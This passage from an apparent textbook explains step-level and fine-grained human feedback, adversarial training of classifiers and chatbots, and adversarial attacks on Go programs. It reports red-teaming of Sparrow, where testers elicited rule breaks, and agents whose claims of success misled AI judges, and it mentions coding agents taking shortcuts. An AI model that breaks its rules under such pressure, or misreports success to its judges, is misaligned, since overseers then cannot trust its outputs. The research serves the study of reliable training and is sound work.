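1. 5 × 12 = 60, so the teacher bought 60 pens.
2. 60 − 18 = 42, so there are 42 pens to share.
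3. 42 ÷ 6 = 8, so each pupil gets 8 pens.
4. 8 + 2 = 10, so each pupil now has 10 pens.

The third step is wrong, because 42 ÷ 6 is 7, and each pupil really has 9 pens. The record of this failure depends on what the tester has to report.

| Report | Record | What training can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the final answer | Wrong | At least one of the four steps is wrong |
| Comparison with an attempt that failed at step 1 | This one is better | This solution deserves a higher value than the other |
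| Step label | Steps 1 and 2 right, step 3 wrong | The solution is sound up to step 3 and fails there |

A reward model that learns from final answers typically gets the same target for every step, so here the correct line "5 × 12 = 60" would be marked wrong along with the rest of the solution. With enough examples, training can still separate the harmless lines from the harmful ones, as it did with the moments in a clip. But on hard problems, nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so labeling one more attempt "wrong" adds little information.

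A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six a day, then doubled this because "there are 2 days in a day" and got the correct answer, 12. A check of only the final answer would accept this solution, so training on the result encourages the same kind of reasoning.

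### Collecting 800,000 step labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-level problems from the MATH dataset. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Testers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

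At first, testers chose among several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of true statements that made no progress, and testers spent much of their time on repetitive text. After collecting about 5% of the labels, the team switched to showing complete solutions and ended each task at the first negative label. On the pens problem, a tester would mark the first two steps positive and the third negative, and would not label the fourth.

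Stopping at the first error keeps the testers' work down. Without an answer key, they have to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is right, so recording its position takes little extra effort. Stopping there also made the experiment fairer, because for a wrong solution the step labels add only the position of the first mistake to a plain verdict. Testers also don't need a rule for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, as in the ticket question.

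The team chose to show testers mostly wrong solutions that looked convincing. After each of ten rounds, they retrained the reward model, used it to score many new solutions, and picked those with high scores but wrong final answers. The reward model had scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these, unless the automatic answer check was wrong. Reviewing solutions with obvious blunders would have used testers' time on errors the reward model could already detect. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in the right answer, but testers still marked 74% of the steps as correct.

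In a smaller experiment, with labels from a large reward model instead of people, this selection made each label worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. Christiano's team had gained little from showing testers the clips on which its reward models disagreed. One likely reason is that disagreement only suggests an error, while a high score for a wrong answer confirms one. Selecting high-scoring wrong answers therefore requires problems with known answers.

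Before joining the main phase, testers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 problems with known mistakes into every round and dropped testers whose accuracy fell too far.

### Turning step scores into a solution score

A reward model trained on step labels is a *process reward model*, and one trained on final results is an *outcome reward model*. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model to predict the probability that each step is correct. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied these probabilities:

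solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the model gives the four steps of the pens solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90. The product is 0.17, while the average, 0.76, would largely hide the bad step. Multiplication penalises longer solutions, since four steps at 0.98 give 0.92 and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but in practice the share of problems solved was almost the same (77.6%, compared with 78.2% for the product).

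They tested the reward models by having GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and checking whether the top-ranked one had the right answer. The process reward model reached its 78.2% on 500 MATH problems kept out of training. It beat the outcome reward model at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

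These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team ran a controlled comparison using small reward models trained on the same set of solutions. The large process reward model labelled each step for some of them and gave a single verdict on each solution's reasoning for others. A third group learned only from whether the final answer was correct. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and verdicts on the reasoning clearly beat checks of the final answer. The benefit therefore comes partly from judging the reasoning and partly from locating the mistake.

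Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4. Their results show that step labels produce a better reward model, but are weaker evidence that step labels produce a better policy.

### Why an earlier study found little difference

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, had run a similar comparison on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Their testers marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that is false or has to be undone for the solution to succeed. When reward models chose among 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with step labels and 14.8% with outcome labels. Among the solutions with right answers, 3.5% had faulty reasoning with step labels and 4.4% with outcome labels, a difference well within the uncertainty.

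The gap was probably small because only 1,560 solutions had usable step labels, about a fiftieth of OpenAI's number. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, which had already learned from 96 automatically graded solutions for each of some 7,100 problems. The experiment therefore measured what a few step labels add to a very large number of outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues similarly found in their own data that a small amount of step labelling matched a large amount of outcome labelling, and outperformed it as the number of step labels grew.

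The type of problem matters as well. In primary-school arithmetic, faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, so the final answer is a good guide to whether the steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model to learn than working out the final answer.

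The outcome reward model could not fully make up for a policy that had never trained on human reasoning. When the researchers trained a policy only on whether its final answers were right, 12.4% of its right answers contained faulty reasoning, even after the reward model had picked the best solutions. This fell to 5.5% when they also used the reward model's scores in training. Only users who need the working, such as a school that shows it to pupils, would notice the difference.

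Reliable testers were hard to find, even though the sums were easy. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a screening test by finding the first major mistake in three out of four solutions. The researchers later removed four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, and lost 21% of their labelled data as a result. The remaining testers agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time when they checked solutions to difficult problems, most of which reached the wrong answer.

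On solutions with right answers, two testers agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was sound, but two people who approve almost everything will often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached only 0.34. An automatic check can't find subtle errors behind a right answer, and testers also find them much harder to agree on.

### Separate labels for separate faults

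Unlike a step in a sum, which is either right or wrong, a sentence in an essay can be true and still irrelevant. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked testers to mark three kinds of fault in answers based on supplied passages. The testers marked individual phrases as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and whole sentences as false or unverifiable. They reported missing information for the answer as a whole, because an omission has no position in the text.

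The researchers chose these units after comparing two testers' marks on 300 answers. The testers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a false statement. They also agreed more about each specific fault than about which of two answers was better.

Each fault got its own reward model. The ones for relevance and facts give +1 for a clean piece of text and −1 for a faulty one, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Take an answer of three short sentences, all relevant, of which the second is false. Training rewards the sentences with

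0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, then 0.8

and adds a weighted score for completeness at the end. The penalty falls on the false sentence instead of the entire answer.

Because the rewards are added together, every extra true sentence raises the total, and only the relevance labels discourage padding. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the policy copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the model for facts instead, the policy answered directly but invented things. The three weights therefore determine how much irrelevant text to accept to avoid one false statement. The project's designers have to set this trade-off in advance, whereas in an ordinary comparison each tester makes it privately.

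This policy made fewer mistakes of every kind than one trained on overall preferences. Testers judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 cases, and the other policy's more complete in 9.5%. The overall judgement was much closer. Testers preferred this policy's answers in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other's in 49 (24.5%), with the rest tied, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment in the same work gives cleaner evidence that the position of a reward matters. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to be less toxic, using an automatic toxicity detector to compute the rewards. One run received a single reward for the finished text, and the other received a reward after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 in the first run and to 0.081 in the second, which also produced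 more fluent text. Both runs used the same detector, so the second run's advantage came from tying each reward to the sentence responsible.

### Written criticism and edited answers

A tester who has found a mistake can also explain or repair it. Wu and colleagues describe two earlier ways of using written criticism. In the first, a model rewrites the answer in response to the criticism, a reward model picks the best of several rewrites, and the original model is trained to imitate it. In the second, the system stores the criticism and supplies it to the model when a similar task comes up. This requires no training, but because the model's weights stay the same, it improves only when the system retrieves the right comment.

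Criticism of this kind comes from people. AI-written criticism, which some projects show to testers to help them judge, raises separate questions.

An edited answer is easier to convert because it is a correction. Direct preference optimisation also locates the start of the mistake automatically when it compares the edited answer with the original. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a tester corrects step 3 of the pens solution and leaves steps 1 and 2 alone, the terms for those first two steps cancel in the difference that the loss depends on. Training then responds only to the text from the first changed word onward. If the tester rewrites the whole solution in a different style, nothing cancels, and the policy learns the style along with the correction.

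Testers often struggle to make small repairs. Uesato and colleagues first asked testers to correct the faulty step, but abandoned this approach. Some testers wrote the result before the calculation, which is a poor pattern for a model that produces text in order. Others followed the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid route. The researchers had no easy way to measure agreement between testers, because two good corrections can be worded differently. Writing also takes longer than marking. In the work on separate faults, testers took about six minutes to mark an answer, while writing one from scratch had taken about 15 in an earlier project.

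### Step scorers and automatic labels in 2026

Hiring experts to label every step is hard to scale, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) points out, and developers have found several substitutes. A common one is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If, for example, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded after step 2 of the pens solution and only one succeeded after step 3, step 3 would probably be wrong. The count can mislead, because a model sometimes recovers from a wrong step or fails after a right one.

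*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same approach for agents, whose individual actions often aren't clearly right or wrong and have to be judged by how the task turns out. It also mentions step scorers trained with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically. Its own method replaces the learned step scorer with a program that checks each step against a declared type. Such a check needs no labels and is unaffected by flattery, but a check of type alone would accept 42 ÷ 6 = 8, because 8 is a number.

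*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current systems find errors in 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. A system has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a system that approves everything scores zero.

| System | Maths | Science and logic |
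|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight step scorer trained on OpenAI's human labels | 56.5 | 18.7 |
| Similar-sized step scorer trained with formal verification | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Best step scorer (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B) | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

The maths figures come from ProcessBench, an older test, so scores may fall between the columns partly because the other test is harder. But the general models' scores fall much less than those of the step scorers, most of which were trained only on maths. The first two rows suggest that automatic labels can roughly match human ones, although the two scorers differ in more than their labels.

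The systems also fail in different ways. On faulty solutions, the four best step scorers missed the first error 53% of the time on average, and 67% of the time when it was an error of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning missed only 18%, but in 42% of faulty solutions it flagged an earlier step that was correct. If a developer uses such scores as rewards, a system that misses errors will reinforce them, and one that flags too many steps will discourage sound reasoning. Developers can find out which problem they have by checking samples of accepted and flagged steps by hand.

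Three human annotators labelled each solution to make the answer key for this test. Each annotator spent about ten minutes and earned two dollars per solution, and they exchanged written reasons when they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 15% of the material, partly because some disagreements remained. Researchers now label much of their training data automatically, but they still rely on people to find out whether those labels are any good.

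### Human verdicts on long computer tasks

An agent that operates a computer may take a hundred steps to finish one task, and the tester has to work out from screenshots whether it succeeded. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, gathered human verdicts on 1,019 such runs across web, phone and desktop tasks:

1. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and colleagues rejected the ambiguous or impossible ones, which left about 800.
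2. Agents based on four families of models attempted the tasks, and an automatic filter removed runs that had failed for technical reasons, such as a lost connection.
3. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and stated thought in a run and decided whether it had succeeded.
4. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and either decided or discarded it.

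A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the computer. Annotators tagged each failed run with the kinds of error that caused it, but did not label every step. Errors in reasoning or planning were involved in 86% of the failures. Annotators scored successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the task.

Labelling and reviewing the runs, and rechecking the hardest ones, took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run in the final set. At that rate, 100,000 runs would take about 40 people a year of full-time work. Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore labelled their training corpus of about 100,000 judgements without new human work, and used the human verdicts to test AI judges.

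None of the 27 judges reached 70% on the 284 hardest runs, and the average was 52%. Human annotators had disagreed on most of these runs, so they were difficult for people too. But the judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had declared the task complete, because they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. Automatic labels for long tasks therefore need a human check mainly when the label is "success".

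### When locating the error is worth the work

Marking an error takes the least extra time when the tester has to find it anyway. At the speeds CH-Wang's team measured for long answers, testers could make 859 plain comparisons in 100 hours of work, or 791 if they also marked passages and gave reasons. Marking is worthwhile if the marks are more useful than the 68 lost comparisons, which seems likely when an answer mixes good and bad parts.

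When a program can check the result, outcome labels are almost free, while having one person label the steps of 1,000 solutions would cost about 2,000 dollars at the *LSR-Ben* rate. Paying for step labels makes sense if users will rely on the reasoning, if wrong methods often reach right answers, or if the system fails so often that a "wrong" label is no longer informative. In the last case, it is best to spend the money on labeling wrong solutions that look convincing.

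A short trial can show whether testers are able to locate the errors. Two testers independently mark the same 50 faulty outputs. If they agree that an output is bad but mark different words, having them mark a larger unit, such as the sentence, may solve the problem. If they still disagree, the fault may have no single location, as with an omission or a poor plan, and labeling the type of fault will be more reliable than labeling its location.

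## Searching for failures and training on them

Most of the testers described so far judged whatever the system produced. That works for common mistakes, because an ordinary sample contains plenty of them. To find rare mistakes, testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and engineers add the failures to its training data, a method called *adversarial training*. Tesauro proposed something similar for backgammon, writing positions by hand to target his network's worst blunders.

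### Why random checks miss rare errors

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and testers check 1,000 outputs at random. The chance that none of them contains the fault is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905

so the testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check about 30,000 outputs. A service that produces a million outputs a day would meanwhile produce the fault about 100 times a day.

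Comparing two versions of a reliable system takes even more checking. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to reject story sentences in which a character gets hurt. They had people label 100,033 ordinary excerpts, each at least twice, and ran four versions of the classifier on them. Of the 2,447 excerpts with an injury, each version missed two or three. Even with over 200,000 human judgements, the difference was too small to show which version was best.

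A deliberate search finds more failures per hour, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. Even if testers break a system in 8% of their attempts, ordinary users may see those failures far less often.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, worked on a classifier that marks messages as safe or offensive. Their definition of offensive was anything that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. They worked in a cycle:

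1. The team trained a first classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each.
3. The team collected 1,000 messages that had got through, mixed them with safe messages and retrained the classifier.
4. Crowdworkers attacked again, and a message now counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the newest one.

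A failing input usually needs a label before a model can be trained on it. Here, crowdworkers submitted only messages they considered offensive, so each message was already labeled.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In a sample of successful messages from the first round, none contained profanity, compared with 13% of messages from crowdworkers who had no classifier to beat. The successful messages more often relied on figurative language, negation or knowledge of the world.

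That comparison group wrote 3,000 offensive messages, as many as the three rounds had produced, and the team trained a separate classifier on them. The team then tested both classifiers on held-out messages from the three rounds. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and most of its flags are correct. The classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 42, and the one trained on messages from the three rounds scored 68. The second classifier had an advantage because its training messages came from the same kind of attack as the test messages, but the gap shows that more ordinary data would have been a poor substitute.

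Dinan and colleagues then let crowdworkers reply within a conversation, and the average score rose again, to 2.89. Many of the new messages were harmless on their own. In one example, someone mentions working at a petrol station, and the other person replies that they need to follow their dream so they don't end up working at one. The classifier was given only the reply, so it could not distinguish this insult from a harmless remark about ambition. Tesauro's network had a similar fault when the same input represented both a good move and a bad one. Giving the classifier the earlier conversation, with a marker for where the new message began, raised F1 on these messages from 59 to 66.

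### Testing one rule at a time

Crowdworkers who can attack however they like may keep returning to the failure that is easiest to find. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. One rule was not to offer financial advice. They gave each tester one rule and asked the tester to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The tester then judged whether it had.

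The team used these judgements to train a reward model that takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. Other testers chose the best of several replies, and the team used their choices to train a separate reward model for preference. It then put the two rewards on a common scale and added them. The team also used the hostile conversations as starting points for reinforcement learning, so that Sparrow was trained to answer people who were trying to mislead it.

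Training on the preference reward alone made the chatbot more popular with testers but also made it break the rules more often. Adding either the rule reward or hostile conversations to the training lowered the rate of violations, and adding both lowered it the most.

The finished Sparrow broke the chosen rule in 8% of the conversations in which testers tried to make it, not counting the cases where the testers were unsure. That figure is an average, and training brought no improvement on five of the rules: those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect the testers' well-being, and Sparrow could often find web pages that supported a bad answer. Many of the people comparing replies had also never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies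 that broke them.

A project with two groups of testers should therefore check whether the groups are rewarding opposite behaviour, for example by having the rule testers review a sample of the replies the other group preferred.

Testing single conversations also misses faults that appear only across many of them. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow could follow the rules better and still show more bias in its answers overall.

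### How much longer testers needed to find a failure

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research measured the effect of adversarial training by how long testers took to find a mistake. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier accepted or rejected it.

The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts. Contractors then wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. Finally, contractors used an editing tool that showed how the classifier responded to their text and suggested changes. The team retrained the classifier after each stage, keeping the dataset the same size by removing an ordinary excerpt for each new one.

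| Average time to find one failure | First classifier | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44 minutes is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The failures the contractors found later also tended to be milder, with injuries or deaths implied instead of explicit. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves with the same tool, they still found direct injuries that it missed. A more skilled tester might therefore need much less time than the contractors did.

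The team also checked whether the fixes had created new weaknesses. The earlier versions also got most of the final classifier's failure cases wrong, so these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

As a system improves, each new example takes longer to find. At 13 minutes per find, 1,000 finds take about 217 hours, and at 26 minutes they take about 433. Some finds also turn out not to be real failures. Contractors were supposed to submit only stories they believed contained an injury, yet other people labelled just 46% of the hand-written training examples as injurious. A project that accepts the finder's judgement, as Dinan's and Glaese's teams did, avoids this second round of labelling but may train on the finder's mistakes.

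### AlphaGo's testers and its delusions

The board game Go offers a cleaner test of whether such repairs last, because the rules decide who wins. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan Hui then became an adviser to the team and played against the program to find its weaknesses before its match with Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won that match 4–1 in March 2016, but it lost the fourth game after misjudging the position that followed Lee's 78th move. Months of testing by a professional had not removed the weakness. That June, Aja Huang of DeepMind said that the team had fixed it and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after the same move.

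The developers called such misjudgements delusions. One of them told Communications of the ACM that the team had gathered 100 positions that caused delusions. AlphaZero, a successor that learned entirely by playing against itself, judged every one correctly without any training aimed at them, he said. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. He concluded that developers should trust reinforcement learning to find and correct the gaps in a program's knowledge.

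Those 100 positions were good evidence about delusions the team already knew about, but they could not reveal a position that neither the testers nor self-play had reached.

### Positions that players reported

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, also learns from self-play. When it misjudges a position, its developers train it on that position by starting some of its practice games there. The tester only has to supply the position, not the right move, because the results of those games show which moves work.

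For the networks in KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5–10% of the data used as starting positions or suggested moves came from human games and other outside sources. One target was the "flying dagger", a very complicated opening sequence in a corner of the board. According to the release notes, the new networks would play the flying dagger better but might be slightly weaker in games against KataGo itself, perhaps because they had to learn many shapes that rarely occur in those games.

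The flying dagger repair did not carry over to other programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from later experiments, includes a game in which the professional Ryan Li played the flying dagger against a new program trained without KataGo's special positions. The new program seems to have the same weakness. Developers who replace a system therefore need to keep the failing inputs and train the new system on them.

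### The ring that KataGo misjudged

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) automated the search for weaknesses by training a second program, the attacker, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned which moves led to wins.

The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained the attacker again, and it found a much more serious weakness.

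The new attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

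Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against one top Go program. The strategy also worked against several other leading programs.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions with rings. As players online reported other positions that fooled the program, the developers added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program beat the original attacker every time.

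In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the repaired version could also beat an attacker trained against it. In the table, a *visit* is one step of KataGo's look-ahead, and 64 per move are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's strategy | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
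| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exploited a new kind of mistake. KataGo gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an attacker, which beat the May 2024 version of KataGo with a larger ring.

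One possible explanation is that KataGo had practised too few of these positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran nine rounds of attack and defence in which 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest attacker. Each new defender soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on and could still beat the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker, which trained against the final defender, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

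A separate attacker, which had seen none of the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection. In the original attack, success against shallow search had quickly carried over to deep search.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might be at fault, because it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may fail to track large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against opponents with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

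### Does training repair a class of error?

To a human player, all the rings involve the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues note that the variations are subtle and about equally easy for people to handle. KataGo learned to defend against each version it practised but not against the next one. If the class of error is "misjudging rings", training corrected the error on the practised examples and close variants, but KataGo still misjudged other rings.

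The experiments with text are more encouraging. After training on messages that testers found in only the first round, Dinan's classifier scored 32 on messages from the third round, which had already fooled a classifier with two rounds of training. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 12. Ziegler's classifier also became harder to fool with the editing tool before it had trained on any examples made with the tool.

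Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) found a similar result for language models in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They had a program search for good answers that a reward model scored too low and bad answers that it scored too high. They added these to the training data with the right order of preference and retrained the model. When they altered test answers superficially, for example by making them longer, the retrained model's accuracy fell less on average than that of an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same. The test alterations came from a separate process, so the model had learned more than the examples it was given. But no person checked the new training pairs, and they suggest adding a round of human judgement.

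Part of the difference between Go and text may come from how hard the attackers searched. Ziegler's contractors worked by hand for less than an hour per find, while the Go attackers used the equivalent of hundreds of days of training on a single graphics processor. A repair that doubles the time a contractor needs to find a failure may do little against an automated search, and Ziegler's researchers could still find serious failures. Nobody has shown that a text classifier would hold up better than KataGo against an equally determined attacker.

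The systems also differed in what they had already learned. Ziegler's classifier began as a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it probably already had some concept of injury and needed examples mainly to learn where the boundary lay. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's network never learned a general concept of a ring. If this explanation is right, training on a few hundred discovered failures can correct a concept that a system applies badly but may not teach it one that it lacks.

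This work continues in both fields. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training on blind spots and misjudged positions as ongoing through 2025. In 2026, the Qwen Team was still looking for new shortcuts taken by its coding agents.

### What the repairs cost

A system can become harder to attack by rejecting more of everything. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always replies "I can't answer that" would be perfectly harmless but not very useful.

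Dinan's experiment shows how large this tradeoff can be. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the first classifier caught 81.5% of the offensive ones, and 85.3% of its flags were correct. After three rounds, the retrained classifier caught 86.1%, but only 71.4% of its flags were correct. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the results work out as follows:

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
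| Offensive comments caught | 815 | 861 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 141 | 346 |

The repaired classifier caught about 45 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones. For a chatbot, each wrong flag could mean a needless refusal. The classifier trained on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages wrongly flagged about 178 comments, so extra data alone does not explain the rise in wrong flags.

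Ziegler's classifier rejected 25.5% of harmless excerpts before adversarial training and 24.5% after. One likely reason the rate barely changed is that the training data included many near misses, stories that a contractor had submitted as injurious but that other people labelled harmless. In Dinan's data, every comment that testers found was labelled "offensive", and the safe examples came from friendly small talk. A classifier trained on those two extremes sees few examples of hostile-sounding comments that are acceptable.

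Rejecting a quarter of harmless text did not noticeably reduce the quality of Ziegler's stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. But when a chatbot refuses a reasonable medical question, the person who asked gets no answer. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on what the system can do after rejecting an output.

Training a Go network on a narrow set of positions can make it forget how to play others. KataGo's developers tuned one network for months on 9×9 boards, including many positions that the main network had misjudged, and it became one of their strongest at that size. But they warn that it will have forgotten how to judge positions on boards of other sizes. When they trained KataGo on a single famously difficult problem, they used ordinary games for 30% of the training to prevent this, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

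### Testing a repair

Retesting a system on the failures it was trained on shows only whether it has learned those cases. To find out whether it has learned more, a team can hold back one kind of failure. Suppose testers have found 400 failures of four kinds, 100 of each. The team trains a trial version on three kinds and tests it on the fourth. If the trial version fails on 95 of those 100 inputs, training on the other three kinds has barely helped with the fourth. If it fails on 30, training has taught it something that the four kinds have in common. The team can then train the release version on all 400.

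The next check is a fresh search, since testers may find new kinds of failures. Ziegler's team assigned each contractor a random version of the classifier each day without revealing which one, then divided the total search time by the number of confirmed failures. An average based on 25 failures has a standard error of about 20%, which is enough to detect a doubling of the time per failure but not a small improvement. Some of the testers should be new to the project, because people who have spent weeks on one system tend to repeat attacks that used to work.

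The same trial needs a set of harmless inputs that resemble the failures, such as blunt criticism for an offensive-language classifier or a sports injury report for a chatbot that must avoid gore. Ordinary harmless inputs are too easy to show whether the system now rejects anything that resembles a failure testers found. If testers take twice as long to find a failure but the system also rejects twice as many of the harmless lookalikes, it may have become more cautious without getting better at telling them from real failures.

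## Measuring how often testers are right

Two testers who give an answer the same verdict may both be wrong, so a project has to distinguish three quantities. Agreement between testers is how often two of them reach the same verdict on the same item. Agreement with the designers is how often a tester reaches the verdict that the people who wrote the instructions would have reached. Accuracy is how often the verdict is correct. It is defined only where a right answer exists, as with the 8 dollars of change in the ticket question. If the instructions contained a wrong answer to that question and everyone followed them, both kinds of agreement would be 100% and accuracy would be zero.

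### Agreement rates in published projects

The agreement rates for summaries and for InstructGPT are mostly between 70% and 80%. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, pairs from one early model | Testers with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries, pairs from one early model | Researchers with each other | 73% |
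| Summaries, training data | Testers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Testers who produced the training data, with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Testers who produced none of it, with each other | 77% |

The rates for summaries are somewhat inflated, because Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement with researchers only on comparisons where both people had a preference. The team defined a good summary as one they judged good themselves, so agreement with the researchers is the project's closest measure of accuracy. But the researchers disagreed with each other about which summary was better in about a quarter of cases.

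Agreement rates also depend on which pairs people compare. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, and about 80% when one summary came from an early model and the other from a person. A project's agreement rate can therefore fall as its policy improves and the answers become harder to tell apart, even if the testers stay just as careful. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons, but their verdicts were then no longer independent.

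InstructGPT's second group of testers did not take the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why. Screening testers for agreement with the designers may do little to make them agree with each other, or the second group may have judged easier material.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every question has one right answer and two possible verdicts, and each tester is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two testers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

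agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

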